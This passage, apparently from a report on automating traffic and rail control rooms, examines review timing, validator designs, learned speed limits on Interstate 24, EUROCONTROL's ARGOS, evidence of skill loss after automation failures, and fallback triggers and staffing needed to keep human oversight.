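If an operator is free three-quarters of the time, finishes half her reviews and catches 80 percent of bad plans when she has enough time, she will stop only 30 percent of all bad plans. The actual share may be lower, since a bad plan can take longer to check than a good one.

The problem is worse when two recommendations arrive together. With a 60-second window and 40 seconds per review, the operator finishes reviewing the second plan 20 seconds after it takes effect.

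The control room should therefore time reviews on busy shifts in confirmation mode and set a veto window long enough for most of them to finish, for instance 95 percent. The Irish controllers who judged disguised copies of their own solutions seldom ran out of time, but a diversion that requires two camera checks and a call to the police may need several minutes. With a window that long, veto mode would save little time over confirmation. A "hold" button would help operators who need more time for a review, though not if they are away from the desk. Pressing it would stop the countdown for that one plan, which would then lapse unless the operator approved it.

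### Germany's autopilot for interlockings

German signallers still have to enter by hand each change that a dispatcher phones through, which adds work and delay during disruption. DB InfraGO, which runs the dispatching assistant ADA-PMB, is developing a new system that will recalculate dispatching decisions at short intervals. It has no automatic connection to the interlockings. Wühr, Schön and colleagues, in *Autopilot für Stellwerke*, describe a planned "autopilot" that would provide one:

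1. The dispatching system issues a new timetable for a train.
2. A program called the generator turns it into a plan that lists each route the train needs, from signal to signal, with timings.
3. The generator compares the train with the track and marks any stretch the train cannot use, which leaves that stretch to the signaller.
4. A second program, the validator, repeats the comparison. If it finds an unsuitable stretch that the generator failed to mark, it rejects the whole plan and deletes any older plan for that train. The signaller then controls the train manually until a valid plan arrives.
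5. Shortly before the train sets off, the validator checks that the plan still matches the latest timetable and track data.
6. Existing equipment sends the commands to the interlocking at the right time.

Signallers now check whether a train is too tall for a line or needs overhead wires that aren't there. The interlocking does not check this, so connecting the optimiser directly to it would have removed the signallers' check without anyone deciding to remove it. The check is easy to overlook, and the comparison in steps 3 and 4 replaces it.

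The design treats the generator as unsafe and relies on the validator to stop its mistakes, much as a simple monitor can guard a complex controller. The validator should catch a software fault in the generator, but it would miss a wrong rule because both programs use the same list of rules. Some rules are also hard to write. "Electric trains need overhead wires" takes one line, while the rule for exceptional vehicles has to check train categories, model numbers and free text that staff spell in different ways.

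Missing data are another difficulty. Each check can return true, false or unknown, and a cautious system would hand the train to the signaller when the answer is unknown. But some facts, such as which tracks suit freight trains, do not yet exist in machine-readable form, so signallers could have to handle a great many trains.

Wühr and colleagues also explain why the railway cannot apply the signaller's old safety target to the software. The existing arrangement predates modern risk procedures and has no documented numerical target. The law does not allow the railway to apply a target for a person's action unchanged to a machine. Nobody can establish how much a signaller's training and local knowledge contribute to safety, or therefore exactly what the software would have to replace. The railway therefore has to assess the new system from the beginning. In 2024 the autopilot was at the concept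 stage, with a laboratory prototype, a field prototype and a pilot still to come.

### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

A learned system already sets variable speed limits without human approval on a 17-mile stretch of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. It updates the limits at 67 points along the two carriageways every 30 seconds. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a … Variable Speed Limit Control System*, trained it in a traffic simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from a score. The score favoured gradual slowing ahead of a queue and high limits on a clear road, and penalised high limits in congestion.

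The system has very little freedom. It chooses among five limits, from 30 to 70 mph, and further rules narrow the choice:

- A limit may be at most 10 mph above the next one down the road, so drivers approaching a queue see 60, 50, 40 and then 30.
- Limits must stay close to the actual speed of traffic.
- No limit may exceed the maximum for that stretch, which operators can lower for roadworks.
- A single higher limit may not appear between two lower ones.

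The traffic centre's own software checks the speed limits again before the signs change. The second rule excludes unusual limits that might break up stop-and-go waves. The traffic centre accepted this drawback so that it could easily explain the limits to drivers.

From January 2024 the system ran in shadow mode, using live data without controlling the signs, and on 8 March it began controlling them. Zhang and colleagues describe no period when operators approved each limit, which would have been impossible at that rate. The system replaced a rule-based program that had also set limits automatically. For a narrow, frequent action with strict limits, an agency can therefore go from shadow mode to automatic mode without a stage of human confirmation in between. The team has not relaxed its testing since, and by December 2024 it had put 16 software releases through its full procedure, which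 includes about a month of running on live data before a release can control the signs.

In its first six months the system made about 34 million decisions. On stretches with the normal 70 mph maximum, the safety rules left about 98 percent of them unchanged. But at rush hour the rules changed 7 percent of decisions in one direction and 13.5 percent in the other. The overall share of changed decisions is lower because it includes the long quiet hours. None of these percentages count the effect of the 10 mph rule, which removes forbidden choices before the software picks one.

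The learned system usually changed the speed limits within a minute of an unexpected slowdown, while the old program took just over two minutes. Reports of the same events took more than nine minutes on average to reach the traffic centre's database, and some staff now check the cameras when they see an unusual drop in the limits. On 15 weekday mornings, the learned system gave a correct warning of slow traffic 88.6 percent of the time, compared with 74.4 percent for the old program, and the two had almost the same rate of false warnings.

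The system scored 88.6 percent when the researchers judged it by detailed camera data, but 98 percent when they used the same roadside radar that it uses to make decisions. A control room that checks an automatic system only against the system's own sensors will overestimate it in the same way, so at least one check should use a separate data source.

The results on crashes are much weaker. Zhang and colleagues report a 26 percent reduction in the crash rate, but that figure is the sum of a 14 percent fall in crashes at places and times with a lowered limit (from 18.4 to 15.8 a month) and a 12 percent rise in all other crashes (from 23.6 to 26.5). Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6 percent. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier one, fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. The learned system controlled the signs for only the last three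 and a half months of the year after the change, so these figures are mainly evidence about variable speed limits and provide little evidence about learned ones.

### Full automation for the simplest flights

EUROCONTROL's control centre in Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany, has rejected gradually giving software more functions across all traffic. Hendrickx, in *ADVANCED AUTOMATION IN ATC AT EUROCONTROL MAASTRICHT UAC*, argues that this approach inevitably leads to a stage in which software makes the decisions and people only monitor it. The centre prefers to introduce full automation early in a restricted setting and then widen that setting. Hendrickx's argument is a serious objection to moving a whole control room from confirmation to veto to automatic mode, but the centre's approach fits well with moving one class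 of action at a time.

According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the centre's planned ARGOS system will show controllers the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones, and carry them out by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. Hendrickx's slides describe full automation for basic situations and decision support for complex ones. Solutions must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead, so the margin grows as the forecast becomes less certain.

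ARGOS would also check that its instructions have taken effect. After sending an altitude to an aircraft by data link, it would compare the instruction with the altitude that the aircraft reports its crew has selected. Similarly, a road system that orders a sign to change should check what the sign is showing, because a diversion with one blank sign in the middle may be worse than no diversion at all.

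Hendrickx expects liability to shift from operators to organisations and manufacturers, and from negligence to defective products. This shift would partly address the worry that nobody would be accountable without an approver, but only if logs record the data, software version, checks and mode at the time of each action.

ARGOS is still in development. EUROCONTROL's *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026) records a contract for programming work signed on 23 July 2026.

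*Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), by researchers from Delft and Maastricht, argues that when a controller shares a sector with such a system, each flight should be given entirely to one or the other, rather than having the two split the tasks for every flight. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a Delft dissertation, points out that this avoids mixed authority over a single aircraft.

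*Flight Allocation in Shared Human-Automation en-Route* (de Rooij, Borst and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which six professional controllers shared flights with automation. The controllers mostly ignored the software's suggestions about who should take which flight. They gave most flights to the automation once these had a direct, conflict-free path, and kept those that needed a change of level or an unusual route. In effect, they set the automation's operating envelope themselves. That envelope would still need a rule for conflicts between automated flights and their own.

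### Better on ordinary days, worse after a failure

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that more automation clearly improved routine performance and somewhat reduced workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and were less aware of the situation.

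The losses were most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and helped choose the action. In confirmation mode, the software already chooses the plan, so some loss of skill may begin long before anyone removes the approval step. Going back to confirmation will not restore that skill.

The net benefit of automation depends on how often failures happen. If automation saves 5 vehicle-hours in each ordinary incident, and poor recovery after a failure loses an extra 3,000, then one failure in 1,000 incidents leaves a net gain of about 2,000 vehicle-hours. Two failures in 1,000 leave a net loss of about 1,000.

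Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors, accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but argue that those studies do not support applying the results to complex workplaces. This is a good reason not to assume the effect would be the same size in a control room. The direction of the effect is still plausible enough that a control room should measure recovery from failures itself.

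### More work for Dutch rail controllers

Automation can also add work when nothing has failed. Dressler and colleagues report a simulation in Utrecht in which 13 traffic controllers, 6 network controllers and 7 train drivers ran the busy line through Schiphol Airport over seven days. In the morning they worked as they do now, and in the afternoon they handled the same delays and disruptions with every train driving itself between stations under a driver's supervision.

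| Average workload (scale of 1 to 7) | Current trains | Automatic trains |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic controllers, delays | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Network controllers, delays | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Traffic controllers, disruption | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers, disruption | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for delays but not for disruption. Average trust in automation among all participants fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5.

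Dressler and colleagues attribute the extra work to a mismatch between the trains and the traffic management system. Dutch traffic controllers now handle a small delay locally by changing when a route is set, without changing the planned times. Automatic trains follow the planned times, so someone has to change the plan itself. That task moved to the network controllers, whose software neither detected conflicts nor proposed solutions. The automatic trains also used times in seconds, while traffic control's plans use minutes. The controllers did not consider the arrangement acceptable for real operations.

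The trial was small and used an early version of the technology that had software faults, and many of the controllers did not know the stretch of line. But participants found the afternoon scenarios easier because they had seen them in the morning, which should have reduced the workload. Although the trial did not test a traffic management system that acts without approval, it shows that a control room has to redesign jobs and procedures along with the software, and measure workload for everyone affected, including people who never use the new screen.

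### Returning to confirmation mode

A fallback needs triggers that staff have agreed on beforehand, because an operator in the middle of a crisis has little time to debate whether the software is still reliable. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of the AI, and describe a design for electricity networks that warns operators early when the software has low confidence in an action. That is useful, but software can also be confident and wrong, as with a flood beyond the last detector. Other triggers have to come from outside the model. An illustrative set for a road control room might be:

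| Trigger | Immediate response | Condition for resuming automatic action |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of detectors in an area fail | Operators approve every new action there | Fewer than 5 percent missing for 30 minutes |
| Snow, a major event or other conditions outside the envelope | Operators approve the affected actions | Conditions back inside the envelope for an hour |
| Safety rules alter twice the usual share of actions for that hour | Operators approve that type of action | Engineers find the cause |
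| A sign or signal does not confirm a command | The system stops the plan and sounds an alarm | A supervisor checks the equipment |
| A dangerous action reaches the road | Operators approve that type of action everywhere | Reviewers finish an investigation |

The separate limits for stopping and resuming keep the system from switching back and forth every few minutes. The third trigger compares similar times of day because the safety rules on Interstate 24 take effect far more often at rush hour than overnight.

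Any operator on duty should be able to order a return to confirmation mode at once, without asking permission or proving that something is wrong. An unnecessary return usually creates some extra work, but hesitation can do much more harm. Restoring automatic mode should require someone else's agreement, such as a supervisor's after a brief sensor fault or an engineer's after an unexplained error. Where several agencies share a road, each should be able to withdraw its own equipment from automatic mode.

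When an operator takes back control from the system, some plans already under way should run to their end while she approves only new ones. If the system has sent 400 cars down a detour, for example, restoring the normal signal timings immediately could trap them there. The operator needs a list showing which actions are in force, when each one expires and what the system was about to do next.

Confirmation mode is also the wrong fallback for some functions. Nobody can approve 134 speed limits a minute, so a system that sets them needs to fall back on a simpler automatic program or fixed settings. Systems also need a fallback for when nobody responds. If automatic train operation fails and the driver does not take over, the train brakes by itself. Road traffic has no equivalent of an emergency brake, so engineers have to choose a safe default for each action. For a tunnel full of smoke, the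 default should be to close the entrance without waiting for approval.

### Staying able to take over

Operators keep their skills by using them. A control room could switch off automatic action in one area for an hour each week and have operators make the plans themselves. This delays traffic slightly, but it also lets engineers compare the software with unaided staff. Quiet hours are the safest time for this but don't prepare operators well for a storm, so they also need simulator sessions in which the automation fails partway through a major disruption. In these sessions, the control room should time how long operators take to understand the situation as well as how long they take to fix it.

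One research design for air traffic control gives controllers practice during normal work. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control environment* describes an allocator that divides flights between controllers and automation, mainly by how many other aircraft each flight is likely to encounter. It also takes into account a minimum number of flights for each controller. Researchers tried it with two professional controllers, too few to show whether it preserves skill.

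New controllers learn on routine traffic. Hendrickx wants controllers to concentrate on challenging work and leave routine traffic to the machine, which experienced staff may well welcome. But if software takes all the simple flights, trainees will need much more simulator time before they can handle the hard ones, let alone take back a whole sector.

### Too few people to go back

The objection that worries operators most may have little to do with software. Once a system works without approval, managers will be tempted to cut staff, and the control room may then be unable to return to confirmation mode even though the button still exists. The number of operators it needs is

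recommendations per hour × minutes per review ÷ minutes each operator has free per hour

If an operator has 40 free minutes an hour and each review takes two minutes, one operator can handle 20 recommendations an hour. A storm that produces 80 an hour requires four operators. If the control room has cut the shift to two, half the recommendations will lapse unanswered. The operators could rush their reviews to keep up, but then their approval would no longer protect anyone.

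Adding traffic has the same effect as cutting staff. Hendrickx lists "less stress but more traffic" among the benefits of automation. If a controller can safely handle 12 flights and software handles another 8 in her sector, a software failure leaves her with 20. Flow managers can stop more aircraft from entering, but those already there need separation immediately. Until another controller or an independent backup can take over the extra 8 immediately, the sector should be limited to the 12 flights she can handle alone.

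Road and rail control rooms have more options. They can call in staff, pass an area to a neighbouring control room, hold trains at stations or return signals to fixed timings, and operators can review the most dangerous actions first. These measures work only if staff have arranged and practised them. For example, on-call operators who need 45 minutes to arrive cannot help with a queue that will reach a blind bend in ten minutes.

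Before an agency removes the approval step, it can protect its ability to return to human approval by setting a minimum number of trained operators for each shift. Whenever a shift falls below that minimum, the agency can narrow the conditions in which the system may act without approval. Keeping these operators reduces the staff savings, perhaps so much that shorter delays alone must justify the cost of automation. If managers want the full staff savings as well, they are proposing a change they cannot quickly reverse. They then need much stronger evidence than for a trial that operators can end at any moment, including evidence that the automatic backup is safe without operators.
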